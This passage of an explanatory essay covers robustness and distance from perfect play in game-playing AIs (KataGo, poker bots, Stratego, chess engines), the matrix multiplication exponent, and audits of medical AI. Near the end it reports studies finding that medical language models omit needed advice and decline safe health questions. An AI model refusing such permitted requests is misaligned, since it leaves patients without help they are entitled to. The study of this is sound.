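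The newest target in these tests dates from May 2024, and KataGo has since gained larger networks and transformer versions. The vision transformer's losses are a reason not to assume that a change of design has fixed the problem. 강 (2026), in *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*, reports that the top-ranked professional, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo two games to one in July 2026. According to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), Shin had a two-stone start worth about 17 points and five hours a game, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move and could not calculate during his turns. In the second game he chose an opening that settled much of the board early, to protect his lead. The match is weak evidence of how KataGo would fare against a trained adversary.

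### Methods that limit the worst case

Some training methods aim directly for a strategy that no opponent can exploit. They have had their clearest success in poker, where players hide their cards and must stay unpredictable. The best known is counterfactual regret minimisation, in which the algorithm repeatedly plays both sides of a game. After each round, it calculates how much better each player would have done with each alternative. A player's regret is the loss from not having chosen the best alternative against what the opponent actually did.

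Rock-paper-scissors shows how this works. Suppose a player chooses rock and the opponent chooses paper, so the player's payoff is −1. Paper would have tied, so its regret is 1. Scissors would have won, so its regret is 2. The algorithm adds these to running totals and chooses the next move in proportion to the positive totals, which gives scissors two thirds of the time and paper one third. If the opponent learns in the same way, they start to play more rock, and the first player shifts again. The players keep changing how often they choose each move, but each move's average share over all rounds approaches one third.

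In poker, the algorithm keeps separate regret totals for each decision point, defined by what the player can see (their own cards, the shared cards and the bets so far). It weights each regret by how likely the deal and the opponent's choices are to lead to that point. The basic method also evaluates alternatives that neither player currently uses, so a profitable attack can show up as regret even if it never occurs in play. KataGo's self-play is not guaranteed to evaluate large rings in this way.

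Low regret limits exploitability. Suppose player 1 has won w a round on average, and neither player could have gained more than ε a round by using one fixed strategy throughout. Let p be player 1's average strategy. The best reply to player 2's average strategy earns at most w + ε, and it must earn at least the value of the game, so v ≤ w + ε. For the same reason, no opponent can hold p below w − ε. Therefore

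e(p) ≤ (w + ε) − (w − ε) = 2ε.

As the rounds continue, ε shrinks towards zero, and so does the exploitability of the average strategy.

*Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2015) applied a faster version of the method to two-player Texas hold'em with fixed bet sizes. The game has about 3 × 10^14 decision points. The computation covered the whole game 1,579 times in 68.5 days, using 900 core-years. It produced a strategy with an exploitability of 0.986 thousandths of a big blind per game. The big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that open each hand.

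They call the game "essentially" solved because that is not quite zero. Suppose someone plays the best possible counter-strategy without error, 200 games an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years. Luck in a single game has a standard deviation of about 5 big blinds. Over those 61 million games, the counter-strategy would still have about a 1-in-20 chance of finishing behind if its true advantage were

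1.64 × 5 / √61,320,000 ≈ 0.00105 big blinds a game.

The program's exploitability is just below this threshold, so even the opponent best able to exploit it could not reliably distinguish it from a perfect strategy in a lifetime of play. An earlier program, Polaris, beat professionals at the same game in 2008, seven years before the game was essentially solved.

### Strong poker programs that lose to a simple attacker

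The no-limit version of the game lets players bet any amount up to all their chips, which raises the number of decision points above 10^160. The leading programs of 2016 therefore solved a smaller game, which treated similar hands as identical and allowed only a few bet sizes, and translated the solution back to the real game. Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, tested how exploitable this simplification left the programs.

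The attacker can query the program's strategy. It uses the program's bets to calculate the probability of each hand the program might hold, then chooses the action that would earn the most if nobody bet again. The attacker looks only one action ahead, so a true best response would win at least as much.

In that year's computer poker competition, the matches among the top three programs were decided by less than 24 thousandths of a big blind a hand. Lisý and Bowling tested two of the three, and both lost more than 3,180 thousandths a hand to the simple attacker. A player who folds every hand immediately can't win, but loses only 750 thousandths a hand at worst, less than a quarter as much. Of the two programs tested, Act1 was less exploitable, although it had lost its match against the other, Slumbot.

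The same experiments show how a test can miss a weakness. Another program distinguished every possible hand but had trained with only a few bet sizes. The attacker lost 536 thousandths a hand when it used only those sizes, which made the program look safe, but won 2,403 when it could choose from 56 betting options in the last two rounds. Training had aimed for an equilibrium in a simplified game, which left the program exposed to bets outside that game.

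### Stratego

More recent work has extended self-play to Stratego, a board wargame in which each player arranges 40 pieces in secret. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes Ataraxos, a program that cost a few thousand dollars to train. A Stratego player must randomise to keep the pieces hidden. The researchers therefore penalised the program strongly for moving away from random play early in training, then gradually weakened the penalty. When they weakened it too fast, the program improved quickly at first but became predictable, stopped learning and was often easy to exploit.

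Ataraxos played 20 games over three weeks against Pim Niemeijer, the most successful Stratego player ever. It won 15, drew 4 and lost 1. Niemeijer knew that the program would not adapt to him, had time between games to prepare, and earned extra money for wins and draws. The program then won 38 of 40 games against people attending the 2025 world championship.

This is better evidence of robustness than an ordinary match, because a leading expert had a reason to look for weaknesses and several chances to exploit them. But 20 games is far fewer than the million or so that the Go adversary needed, and Niemeijer could not query the network. People had also practised with KataGo for years without finding the ring attack. The results show that Ataraxos is hard for people to beat, but they don't show how it would do against an adversary trained against a frozen copy of it.

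### How well playing strength predicts robustness

*Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks in Legends of Code and Magic* (Rubin, 2026) compares two equally strong card-game programs under the same kind of attack. One is ByteRL, the competition champion, which chooses its moves with a neural network and no search. The other is an agent Rubin built to play against ByteRL. It guesses the opponent's hidden cards many times, plans a turn for those guesses and picks the plan with the best average result. This kind of search is "unsound" in theory because it partly treats hidden cards as if they were known, so it might have made Rubin's agent easier to exploit.

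One version of the agent won 50.5% of its games against ByteRL. Rubin then trained an attacker against a frozen copy of each program. The attacker won 90.1% of games against ByteRL and 61.9% against a version of the agent that considered 16 guesses. If a win counts as +1 and a loss as −1, these results put exploitability at a minimum of about 0.80 for ByteRL and 0.24 for the agent.

The gap is large, but its exact size is uncertain. Rubin ran only one attack per defence. The searching agent also knew the opponent's deck during the attacks but not during the 50.5% match, so the two programs were not exactly the pair that had been evenly matched. A version with 64 guesses lost to its attacker more often, in 69.3% of games. Rubin did not attack the agent that beat ByteRL under official match conditions.

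Testing against a single attacker can also make a program look safer than it is. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, studied programs that control simulated bodies while an attacker distorts their observations. The training settings that produced the strongest attacker against one program often worked badly against another. The study used 2,328 trained attackers per program, while earlier studies typically used 30 to 200.

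A strong program will beat opponents who simply try to play well, and giving the same Go program more search usually made it both stronger and harder to attack. But strength is a poor guide to which of two programs is more robust. The nine-round Go network resisted the original attack far better than its undefended predecessor, though it was weaker in ordinary play. Act1 lost to Slumbot but was less exploitable. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) points out that scores against a fixed set of opponents can even favour fragile programs.

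A program's training method is better evidence of robustness than its average performance, particularly if the method comes with a bound on exploitability that holds in the full game. Such a bound exists for two-player limit poker. For Go, no-limit poker and most larger games, the practical evidence is how much a determined attacker wins, which is hard to interpret without knowing the attacker's access to the program, computing power and number of attempts. Each patch changes the program, so a fair test needs new adversaries trained against the patched version.

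## How far from perfect play are programs that beat every human?

Nobody has solved chess or Go, so we don't know how close the best programs come to perfect play over a whole game. But near the end of a game, there are sometimes few enough possibilities left for a computer to work out the right answer exactly. Researchers at the University of Alberta used such positions to check the chess programs Leela Chess Zero and Stockfish, and later the Go program KataGo.

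### How a computer can know the right move

In chess, the correct answers come from endgame tablebases, which list the result of every position with only a few pieces left, assuming that neither side makes a mistake. A computer builds one by working backwards from every possible checkmate. A position is a win for the player to move if at least one move leaves the opponent in a lost position, and a loss if every move leaves the opponent in a won position. The computer applies these two rules until it finds no new wins or losses, and the remaining positions are draws. Because this takes every legal reply into account, the results are proven. Tablebases now cover all endgames with up to seven pieces, counting the kings (Haque, Wei and Müller, *On the Road to Perfection?*, 2022).

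Go boards fill up instead of emptying, so Go has no general tablebase. But late in some games, stones that nobody can capture divide the board into small regions that don't affect one another. For its tests, *Analysing KATAGO* (Husna and Müller, 2025) uses a solver that analyses each region separately, then compares how much each possible move would improve the position. If one move is better than all the others by this measure, it is optimal and the solver needs no further search. Otherwise, it searches the remaining candidates. The solver can handle endgames whose solutions are more than 60 moves long.

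### Leela Chess Zero and Stockfish

Leela Chess Zero learned chess by playing against itself and combines a neural network with the same kind of tree search as KataGo. Haque and colleagues tested it on nine types of endgame with three or four pieces, using every position in which the choice of move could change the result. They counted a move as a mistake only if it turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss, so taking longer than necessary to win was not a mistake.

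Their totals for the 20.6 million four-piece positions give these error rates:

| Network | Network alone | With 400 search steps |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 10% | 0.8% |
| Best of its series by May 2021 | 0.23% | 0.0035% |

The better network with search made 714 mistakes, or about one in 29,000 positions. With three pieces it made none.

These rates count every position once, however rarely it arises in play. The network alone did worst on unusual kinds of position. A queen nearly always beats a rook, for example, and only 3.4% of the positions in that endgame are draws. The network chose wrongly in about 2% of those draws, compared with 0.25% of all positions in that endgame. KataGo's trouble with rings has a similar pattern, although Haque and colleagues did not check how often the positions Leela got wrong had appeared in its training games.

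Search usually corrected the network, but in some positions it replaced a right answer with a wrong one. In one of them, the pawn move d4 wins and the king move Kb3 only draws. The network gives d4 a probability of 0.356 and Kb3 0.348, so without search it would play d4. But it also estimates the value of the position after each move, and its estimate is higher for Kb3 (0.146) than for d4 (0.105). The search adds each move's average value to a bonus based on its probability. The two bonuses are almost equal, so the mistaken values give Kb3 the higher total and the search favours it.

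The network's estimates are more accurate deeper in the tree. After about 1,500 steps, d4 has the higher total. At 2,200, the search reaches far enough ahead to confirm the win, and d4's average value jumps. From about 2,700 steps, the program plays d4. If it stopped at 1,600, the most steps allowed in the main tests, it would give up the win. Another position needed about 12,000 steps.

In *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?*, Sadmine, Husna and Müller added Stockfish and some five-piece endgames. Stockfish uses a smaller, faster network and a different search method. Without search, it made mistakes in 1.47% of winning positions and 1.67% of drawn ones, while Leela's rates were 1.32% and 1.07%. They set both programs to a rating of 2850, below Stockfish's full strength, so these figures don't describe the programs at their best. Both programs made far fewer mistakes in the four endgames they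 repeated with a 400-position search.

Some of the errors look strange because people with a queen and a rook against a single pawn rarely miss a chance to take it. White, with the queen and rook, was attacking the pawn in 87% of the positions that Stockfish's network got wrong, compared with 57.5% of those it got right. The figures don't show whether taking the pawn was always the winning move. In real games, both programs can avoid errors of this kind by looking up the answer in a tablebase.

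### KataGo

Husna and Müller started from 22 problems in *Mathematical Go*, a book by Elwyn Berlekamp and David Wolfe. In each, White moves first and wins by half a point with perfect play. They also used equivalent versions with clearly separated regions, and created easier positions by having the solver play out some of the problems and by removing parts of one large problem. The table shows how often a strong KataGo network from 2023 or earlier chose a correct move.

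| Test set | Positions | Network alone | With 100 visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original problems | 22 | 58% | 74% |
| Versions with separated regions | 22 | 62% | 77% |
| Positions from the solver's games | 126 | 94% | 98% |
| Parts of one large problem | 371 | 99.6% | 99.7% |

The easier positions often have four to ten winning moves, while the original problems have only one or two. KataGo often had trouble with long corridors, which are narrow strips of the board where several moves are worth almost the same. There it tended to prefer a simple capture worth slightly less than the best move.

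Husna and Müller then doubled the search ten times, up to 102,400 visits. The strong network's success rate rose and then fell. In one problem with four winning moves, KataGo chose one of them after about 1,600 visits but later switched to a losing move. It had rated winning and losing moves about equally, so small changes in the averages could decide its choice. In another problem, only the move K1 wins. After 25,600 visits, KataGo was spending nearly all its search on a losing move, F11. It estimated its chance of winning at below 40% for every move, although the position was a certain win.

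More search eventually corrected the chess errors that Haque and colleagues examined. The Go solutions can be much longer, which may be why the search didn't reach positions that would have exposed the network's misjudgment.

Even a low error rate per move can lose a noticeable share of games. KataGo, using 500 visits a move, kept its win against the solver in 90.8% of games that began from the solver's positions. A player who is right 98.3% of the time has about a 90% chance (0.983^6) of getting six independent decisions all right. Mistakes were also unusually likely to change the result of these games, because White's margin was only half a point. In an ordinary game, a program that is ten points ahead can make many such mistakes and still win.

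### Shin Jin-seo's match against KataGo

A handicap match roughly measures how far a program is ahead of people. In the July 2026 match in Seoul, Shin Jin-seo started all three games against KataGo with two extra stones. He had five hours a game and then 30 seconds a move, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move.

Shin lost the first game heavily, and 羊城晚报 reports that he then thought even one win would be hard. He won the second by 4.5 points, the first time any professional had beaten KataGo in an official game, according to *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승* (천, 2026). He won the third by 11.5 points in 221 moves (권, 2026, *AI 넘은 申의 한 수… ‘인간지능’ 희망을 봤다*).

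The result would be surprising if KataGo's lead over Shin were much more than two stones under these conditions, because a player with a 10% chance of winning each game wins at least two out of three less than 3% of the time. But three games are too few to measure the lead precisely. A 90% chance per game would also fit the result, since a player that strong would still lose at least one game in about 27% of such matches.

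The match does not show that Shin and KataGo are equally strong. 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026) puts his starting advantage in the last game at 18.5 points and his chance of winning at 99%. Such estimates normally assume that both sides play about as well as the program. KataGo had still won overwhelmingly against other professionals with the same handicap, and it won the first game against Shin. It also recovered part of the deficit in the two games it lost, about 14 points in the second and 7 in the third if Shin started both with an 18.5-point lead. These gains are only a rough guide to playing strength, because a player who is ahead may give up points for safety.

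Shin avoided complicated fights and protected his territory, which is sensible play for anyone with a lead. He did not find an exploit like the ring attack. PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* leaves the handicap out of its headline, and the article calls Shin the first human to defeat KataGo. Kellin Pelrine had beaten KataGo years earlier without a handicap by using the ring attack.

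We also can't tell much from the match about how far KataGo is from perfect play. A perfect player might be able to give Shin a handicap only slightly larger than KataGo can, or one several stones larger.

### What it takes to prove that nothing better exists

Proving that a method is optimal requires showing that it achieves a certain result and that no other method can do better. A tablebase does both for a chess position, and the solution of limit poker did both to within a tiny margin. For most problems, showing that no other method can do better is much harder. A recent example is matrix multiplication, one of the most common operations in computing.

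A matrix is a grid of numbers. The ordinary way to multiply two n-by-n matrices takes about n³ multiplications, since the product has n² entries and each needs n of them. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a faster method, which divides each matrix into four blocks and combines them so that only seven block multiplications are needed instead of eight. Using the same method for each block multiplication, and repeating this with smaller and smaller blocks, takes about n^2.81 operations in total. The exponent of matrix multiplication, ω, is the lowest power of n that any method can approach. It can't be below 2, because the product has n² entries.

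Researchers had lowered the upper bound on the matrix multiplication exponent to about 2.37 by 1990, and after that it barely moved. In August 2026, Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues used an AI system to help refine the leading approach, lowering the record from 2.371339 to 2.371177 (*Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve*). Within weeks, an OpenAI system used a different approach to reach 2.258 and then 9/4, or 2.25.

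The new approach works through polynomial multiplication. OpenAI's proof showed that fast algorithms exist without constructing one. Pass (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, gave an explicit version. It recovers c + 2 polynomial products from c multiplications of slightly longer polynomials, where c is a whole number that the designer chooses. Repeating this step many times gives a matrix algorithm with any exponent above

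(3/2) × log(1 + 3/(c − 1)) / log(1 + 2/c).

With c = 10 the exponent is about 2.367, below the old record, and with c = 100 it is about 2.261. As c grows, the ratio of the logarithms approaches 3/2, so the exponent approaches 9/4.

That formula can't go below 9/4, but another method might have. *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam, 2026) showed that no combination of the steps in this type of proof gives a better bound. A different approach could still do better, as one had just done at 2.37.

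On 24 November OpenAI released a proof that rules out every other approach too. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) outlines the argument. If an algorithm beat 9/4 by some fixed margin, one could use it repeatedly to shrink certain networks that test whether all the words in a list are different. But a separate proof shows that such networks can't be smaller than a certain size. Enough rounds of shrinking would take them below that size, so the algorithm can't exist. The exponent is therefore exactly 9/4. OpenAI formalised this result in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step.

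Expert opinion had been a poor guide to the exponent of matrix multiplication, which many researchers expected to be 2. Quanta Magazine's *Mathematicians Inch Closer to Matrix Multiplication Goal* (2021) quotes the computer scientist Chris Umans: "I want the exponent to be two because it's beautiful." The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson had often heard colleagues express extreme confidence in 2, but was sceptical. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026), he writes that the lower bound surprised him even more than the exact value. The long stall near 2.37 was also misleading, because it suggested that no much better method existed when one did.

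"Optimal" here describes only the exponent, which measures how the work grows as matrices become very large and ignores constant factors. Pass calls his algorithm "galactic" because its constant factors are enormous, so methods with worse exponents are faster on any matrix that people actually multiply.

### When the gap matters

A program's gap from perfect play is seldom a reason to reject it, because perfect play is seldom available. Someone choosing between a program and a person needs to know which does better on the cases at hand. The program's regret matters to that choice only if someone can supply a better policy that is practical to use. Tablebases provide one for chess endgames, so it makes sense to use them there. No such policy is available for a whole game of Go, so KataGo's endgame errors are no reason to take advice from a weaker player instead.

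The gap matters more when people treat the system's answers as the truth. Many Go players use KataGo to review their games. Suppose a student reaches the problem where only K1 wins, and plays K1. KataGo would rate the position as already bad and another move as better, so the student would learn to avoid the winning move. A strong player might notice that something was wrong, but most students would reasonably trust the program.

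Using a system to grade others creates a similar problem. Husna and Müller mention two programs for awari, a board game in which players move seeds between pits. People thought the programs were almost perfect until researchers solved the game and found that the programs had played a correct move only 82% and 87% of the time. Suppose each position has one correct move and a test marks players by how often they agree with the first program. A perfect player would score 82%, while an exact copy of the program would score 100%. The test can still rank beginners fairly well, because most of their disagreements with the program are their own mistakes. It fails for players who are better than the program, whose disagreements are most worth checking.

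Finally, people may stop looking for something better because a system already beats everyone. Beating all known alternatives is weak evidence that no better one exists. The record of 2.371177, for example, fell within weeks. A company can sensibly deploy the best system it has today while avoiding a contract that would make it hard to replace. Whether it should keep paying to search for a better one depends on how much an improvement would be worth. Even a proof of optimality rules out improvement only in the quantity it covers. Nobody can improve on an exponent of 9/4, but there is still plenty of room for faster programs on matrices of ordinary size.

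## What do audits find in medical AI that outperforms doctors?

Auditors of medical AI work out where a system is likely to fail and test those cases, because they can't try it out on a million patients the way researchers practised against KataGo. One such audit examined a system that looks for hip fractures on X-rays. The system had done better than five radiologists, and its developers ran the audit and published the results.

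### Sensitivity, specificity and AUC

The hip-fracture system scores each X-ray from 0 to 1, with higher scores for hips that are more likely to be broken. Someone has to choose the operating point, the score above which the system reports a fracture. Sensitivity is the share of fractures the system reports, and specificity is the share of unbroken hips it correctly identifies as unbroken. The main test used X-rays of 200 broken and 200 unbroken hips. With the operating point at 0.62, the system reported 191 of the fractures (95.5% sensitivity) and raised one false alarm (99.5% specificity).

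Lowering the operating point would catch more fractures but also cause more false alarms. To judge the scores without choosing a point, researchers plot sensitivity against the false-alarm rate at every operating point and measure the area under the curve, or AUC. The AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen fractured hip gets a higher score than a randomly chosen unbroken one. It is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for guessing.

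The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't measure whether the operating point is well chosen. If every score were divided by 100, the AUC would stay the same, but no X-ray would score above the operating point of 0.62, and the system would miss every fracture.

### How an audit works

*The medical algorithmic audit* (Liu, Glocker and colleagues, 2022) describes a method for finding failures that summary figures hide. The auditors first write down the system's purpose and intended benefits. The hip system was meant to detect fractures in emergency patients so that hospitals could admit them for surgery sooner and order fewer unnecessary scans.

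Next the auditors trace how each image reaches the system and how each patient moves through the hospital, and they list what could go wrong at each step and what harm would follow. Engineers call this a failure modes and effects analysis. The hip auditors scored each possible failure from 1 to 4 for severity, where 4 meant possible injury or death, and from 1 to 4 for frequency, where 1 meant at most once in six months and 4 meant several times a day. Auditors often add a score for how easily staff would notice the failure, but the hip auditors left it out because most of the failures would be hard to notice. The scores are only for ranking the risks, and Liu and colleagues warn against using them as a pass mark.

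After collecting the data and the results of earlier tests, the auditors run their own tests. Subgroup tests compare the system's accuracy across kinds of patient, such as age groups, and kinds of case, such as fractures in different parts of the bone. Hospital records often don't label the kind of case, so a specialist may have to label the images by hand.

In an error review, an expert examines every mistake and looks for what they have in common. If the expert finds a pattern, the auditors label all the cases that fit it, including those the system got right, and calculate the error rate for that group.

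Adversarial tests deliberately change the input to see what makes a system fail. Liu and colleagues describe a system for detecting COVID-19 on chest X-rays. Researchers showed that the position of the patient's shoulders and the markers labeling the left and right sides of the image could mislead it. In medicine, these tests mostly simulate bad conditions rather than deliberate attacks.

Finally, the auditors decide what to do about the problems they found. Developers can retrain the system or change its decision threshold. Hospitals usually can't change the system, but they can add human checks, keep certain patients away from it or stop using it. Hospitals can also do much of the testing without seeing the system's code, as long as they can submit cases and read the results.

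### The hip-fracture system

*Validation and algorithmic audit of a deep learning system* (Oakden-Rayner, Gale and colleagues, 2022) describes a system trained on 45,786 hip X-rays from the Royal Adelaide Hospital in Australia. On 400 test X-rays from other patients, the system had an AUC of 0.994, compared with a combined AUC of 0.969 for the five radiologists. Its sensitivity and specificity were both higher than those of any doctor in the study.

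The size of the system's lead depends on how the radiologists' uncertain answers are scored. They could answer that a hip was definitely broken, probably broken, probably not broken or not broken, and only "definitely broken" counted as reporting a fracture. The researchers chose this rule to find out how many patients could skip further scans. When they also counted the less certain reports of a fracture, the radiologists' AUC rose to 0.985, and its margin of error included the system's 0.994. The radiologists also had no information about the patients beyond the X-rays.

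But emergency patients often don't have a radiologist available straight away, and five doctors from other specialties, using ordinary ward monitors, had an AUC of only 0.902. The system did nearly as well on a larger set of 4,577 X-rays with a realistic share of fractures, where its sensitivity was 94.5% and its specificity 99.1%.

The subgroup tests found little to worry about. The table shows some of the results. Displacement is how far the broken parts of the bone have moved out of line.

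| Group | X-rays | System's AUC | Radiologists' AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients over 80 | 225 | 0.988 | 0.967 |
| Severe displacement | 74 | 1.000 | 0.946 |
| Mild displacement | 61 | 0.998 | 0.969 |
| Little or no displacement | 9 | 0.964 | 0.982 |
| All | 400 | 0.994 | 0.969 |

The system did worse than the radiologists in only one of the 15 groups, fractures with little or no displacement, which had just nine cases.

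The system made ten mistakes, an error rate of 2.5%. A radiologist reviewed them and noticed several hips with abnormal bones, so the team searched all 400 X-rays for similar cases. They found six, with either severe deformities or Paget's disease, which changes the structure of bone. The system had got three of the six wrong: it missed two fractures and raised its only false alarm of the whole test.

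The system also missed a fracture with obvious displacement, which a doctor would be unlikely to overlook. Heat maps of the parts of the image that most influenced the system suggest that it may have relied on a smooth curve along the inner edge of a healthy hip. In this X-ray, the broken pieces happened to form a similar curve. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues caution that one case can't establish this explanation. Fractures with moderate or severe displacement had an AUC of 1.000, so the system probably scored this one higher than nearly all the unbroken hips, but still below the cutoff of 0.62.

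### Do six cases prove anything?

Apart from the six abnormal hips, the system made 7 mistakes on 394 X-rays, or about 1.8%. If a is the share of patients with abnormal bones, its overall error rate is

0.5 × a + 0.018 × (1 − a).

In the test, 1.5% of patients had abnormal bones, which gives the overall error rate of 2.5%. In a clinic where 10% did, the error rate would be about 6.6%. The system would make more than twice as many mistakes, even though it would be no worse at reading either normal or abnormal X-rays.

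Six cases are too few to support a figure of 50%. Three errors in six are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 12% to 88%, so that clinic's overall error rate could be from about 3% to 10%.

Chance alone is an unlikely explanation for the pattern, though less unlikely than a simple calculation suggests. If the ten mistakes had fallen at random among the 400 X-rays, six hips picked in advance would have included three or more of them about once in 4,600 tries. But the radiologist didn't pick them in advance, and someone who looks through ten mistakes for anything they have in common has many chances to find a coincidence.

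Oakden-Rayner and colleagues accept that such findings may not be statistically reliable, but reply that their audit was meant to find possible hazards, not to estimate error rates. Liu and colleagues likewise say that auditors should confirm a suspected weakness in a larger sample. To measure the error rate on abnormal hips to within about 10 percentage points, auditors would need roughly 100 abnormal hips. If these were as rare as in the test set, auditors would have to collect more than 6,000 X-rays to find that many.

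The reply is a good one as long as nobody treats the 50% as a measurement. A hospital doesn't need an exact rate to justify asking a radiologist to read 1.5% of the X-rays, because doing so adds little work. But someone must recognise the abnormal hips before the system's answer takes effect. Liu and colleagues suggest monitoring the problem and excluding deformed hips if further evidence confirms it. They also warn that excluding groups of patients can leave those patients with worse care.

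### The same operating point at a second hospital

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also tested the system on 81 X-rays from Stanford University Medical Center, 40 of them with fractures. The AUC was 0.980, close to the Adelaide result. But with the operating point still at 0.62, sensitivity fell from 95.5% to 75.0%. The system raised no false alarms but missed ten of the 40 fractures. At its Adelaide sensitivity, it would have missed about two.

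The Stanford data included only 40 fractures, so the true sensitivity there could be between about 60% and 86%. Even 86% is well below the Adelaide figure, and the researchers say the drop would have made the system clinically unusable at Stanford.

The researchers could restore sensitivity to about 97%, but only by lowering the operating point from 0.62 to 0.0001. Specificity then fell to 87.8%, or five false alarms among the 41 unbroken hips. The system still ranked Stanford's X-rays well, but a score of 0.62 no longer indicated the same likelihood of a fracture as it had in Adelaide. Because they chose the new operating point after seeing which hips were broken, it might do somewhat worse on new patients.

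Oakden-Rayner (2021), in *Closing the implementation gap in pre-deployment medical AI study design*, a doctoral thesis that includes an earlier version of the paper, says the team had no reasonable explanation for the shift in scores. They had expected that if a system's AUC held up at a new hospital, its sensitivity and specificity would be fairly stable too.

A hospital therefore needs to test a system on its own X-rays, using cases where the correct diagnosis is known, before relying on an operating point chosen elsewhere. Systems for other diseases need the same local testing. Liu and colleagues reproduce results for a system that looks for diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs. Its specificity ranged from 73% to 92% across ten groups of patients.

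### Hidden subgroups and hospital cues

The abnormal hips are an example of a hidden subgroup, a kind of case that a system handles badly and that nobody has labelled in the data. The consequences can be more serious when the subgroup includes the patients who most need the system. Liu and colleagues describe a system for detecting a collapsed lung on chest X-rays. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung by inserting a tube called a chest drain, so many of the X-rays that showed the condition also showed a drain, and the system learned to look for the drain. Its AUC was 0.87 overall and 0.94 for patients with drains, but only 0.77 for patients without drains, who include those not yet treated.

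A system can also pick up on details of how the hospital works. *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (Badgeley, Zech and colleagues, 2019) describes a different hip-fracture system, trained on X-rays from the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York. A computer could identify the scanner model from the image alone, with an AUC of 1.00, and could often tell whether a doctor had marked the X-ray as a priority. These details help to predict a fracture because patients with fractures tend to go through different departments and scanners from other patients. Information about the hospital's handling of the X-ray, without the image, predicted fractures with an AUC of 0.89, compared with 0.78 for the image alone.

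To find out how much the system relied on such cues, Badgeley and colleagues paired each fracture in the test set with an X-ray of an unbroken hip from a similar patient. As they made the pairs more alike, the cues became less useful.

| How the researchers matched the X-rays | AUC |
|---|---|
| No matching | 0.78 |
| Age and sex | 0.76 |
| Also body mass index, pain and recent falls | 0.67 |
| Also scanner, department, priority and other hospital details | 0.52 |

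An AUC of 0.52 is no better than guessing. Once the cues were gone, the system could not detect fractures at all.

A system working alone can benefit from such cues, as Badgeley and colleagues point out, although the benefit may disappear when the hospital buys a new scanner. The cues also cause problems when the system advises a doctor. A radiologist who knows that the patient has fallen may treat the system's score as separate evidence, even though the score partly reflects the fall. In a simulation, combining the two as if they were independent gave an AUC of 0.84, compared with 0.86 for a system trained on both together.

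Badgeley and colleagues also ran the matching test on an earlier study's results for the Adelaide system, and its AUC stayed at 0.99. This test was less strict because they had fewer hospital details to match. The Adelaide system was also trained on many more fractures, and it crops each X-ray to the hip joint, which removes some of the cues at the edges of the image. The system passed this test, but its scores still shifted at Stanford.

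### Medical language models

Auditing a language model is harder than auditing an AI that reads X-rays, because people can ask it anything in any wording and someone has to judge whether a free-form answer is safe. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) used 100 requests for advice that doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford. For each case, three doctors rated how much harm could come from taking or omitting each action on a long list. The researchers then compared these ratings with the advice of 20 recent language models and four clinical tools that search medical sources before answering.

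Following the advice exactly could have caused severe harm in 2.9% of cases with the best system and 24.6% with the worst, compared with 37% for doing nothing. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to recommend an important test. Some of these may be less serious, because the automatic grader often counted an action as missing if the answer only implied it.

Many of these systems also outperformed doctors. In a separate experiment, 101 general physicians wrote treatment plans for the same cases, and even those with AI help scored lower than many AI systems did alone. But every model did worse on 1,000 variants of the cases, which Wu and colleagues made by changing details that specialists agreed should not affect the advice.

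*IatroBench* (2026), another test of harmful advice, also found that omissions were the larger problem. The six models tested had average harm scores of 0.79 to 2.28 for omissions, and no more than 0.61 for harmful recommendations. A system may also omit advice by refusing to answer. Adiniaev, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Filter Fallback on Consumer Health Questions*, point out that audits have focused more on unsafe answers than on safe questions that a model declines.

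Stress tests can separate models that look equally good on an ordinary test. Shen, Wu and Yu (2026), in *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy*, tested seven models on 240 cases. All seven did well on clean case descriptions, but their results diverged sharply when the researchers made the descriptions more like real patients' accounts. Some compressed models looked stable because they rarely changed their answers under stress, but they had stopped working properly. Consistent answers are therefore poor evidence of robustness unless they are also correct.

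The most disputed of these tests concerns ChatGPT Health, a consumer service that OpenAI launched in January 2026. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) wrote 60 descriptions of patients and presented each in 16 versions, varying the patient's race and sex, obstacles to getting care, and whether friends or family played down the symptoms. The service had to choose one of four levels of urgency, from monitoring at home to going to the emergency department immediately.

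In 33 of 64 responses to emergencies (52%), the service told the patient to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to the emergency department. But those 64 responses came from only four descriptions of two conditions, a severe asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. The service made no such errors in a further 128 responses, to textbook emergencies such as stroke. Pooling the two sets would give an error rate of 17%, so the 52% figure depends heavily on which emergencies the researchers included.

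Irrelevant details in a patient's description could also change the responses. For one patient with suicidal thoughts, all 16 responses included a message about crisis support. After the researchers added normal laboratory results to the description, none of them did.

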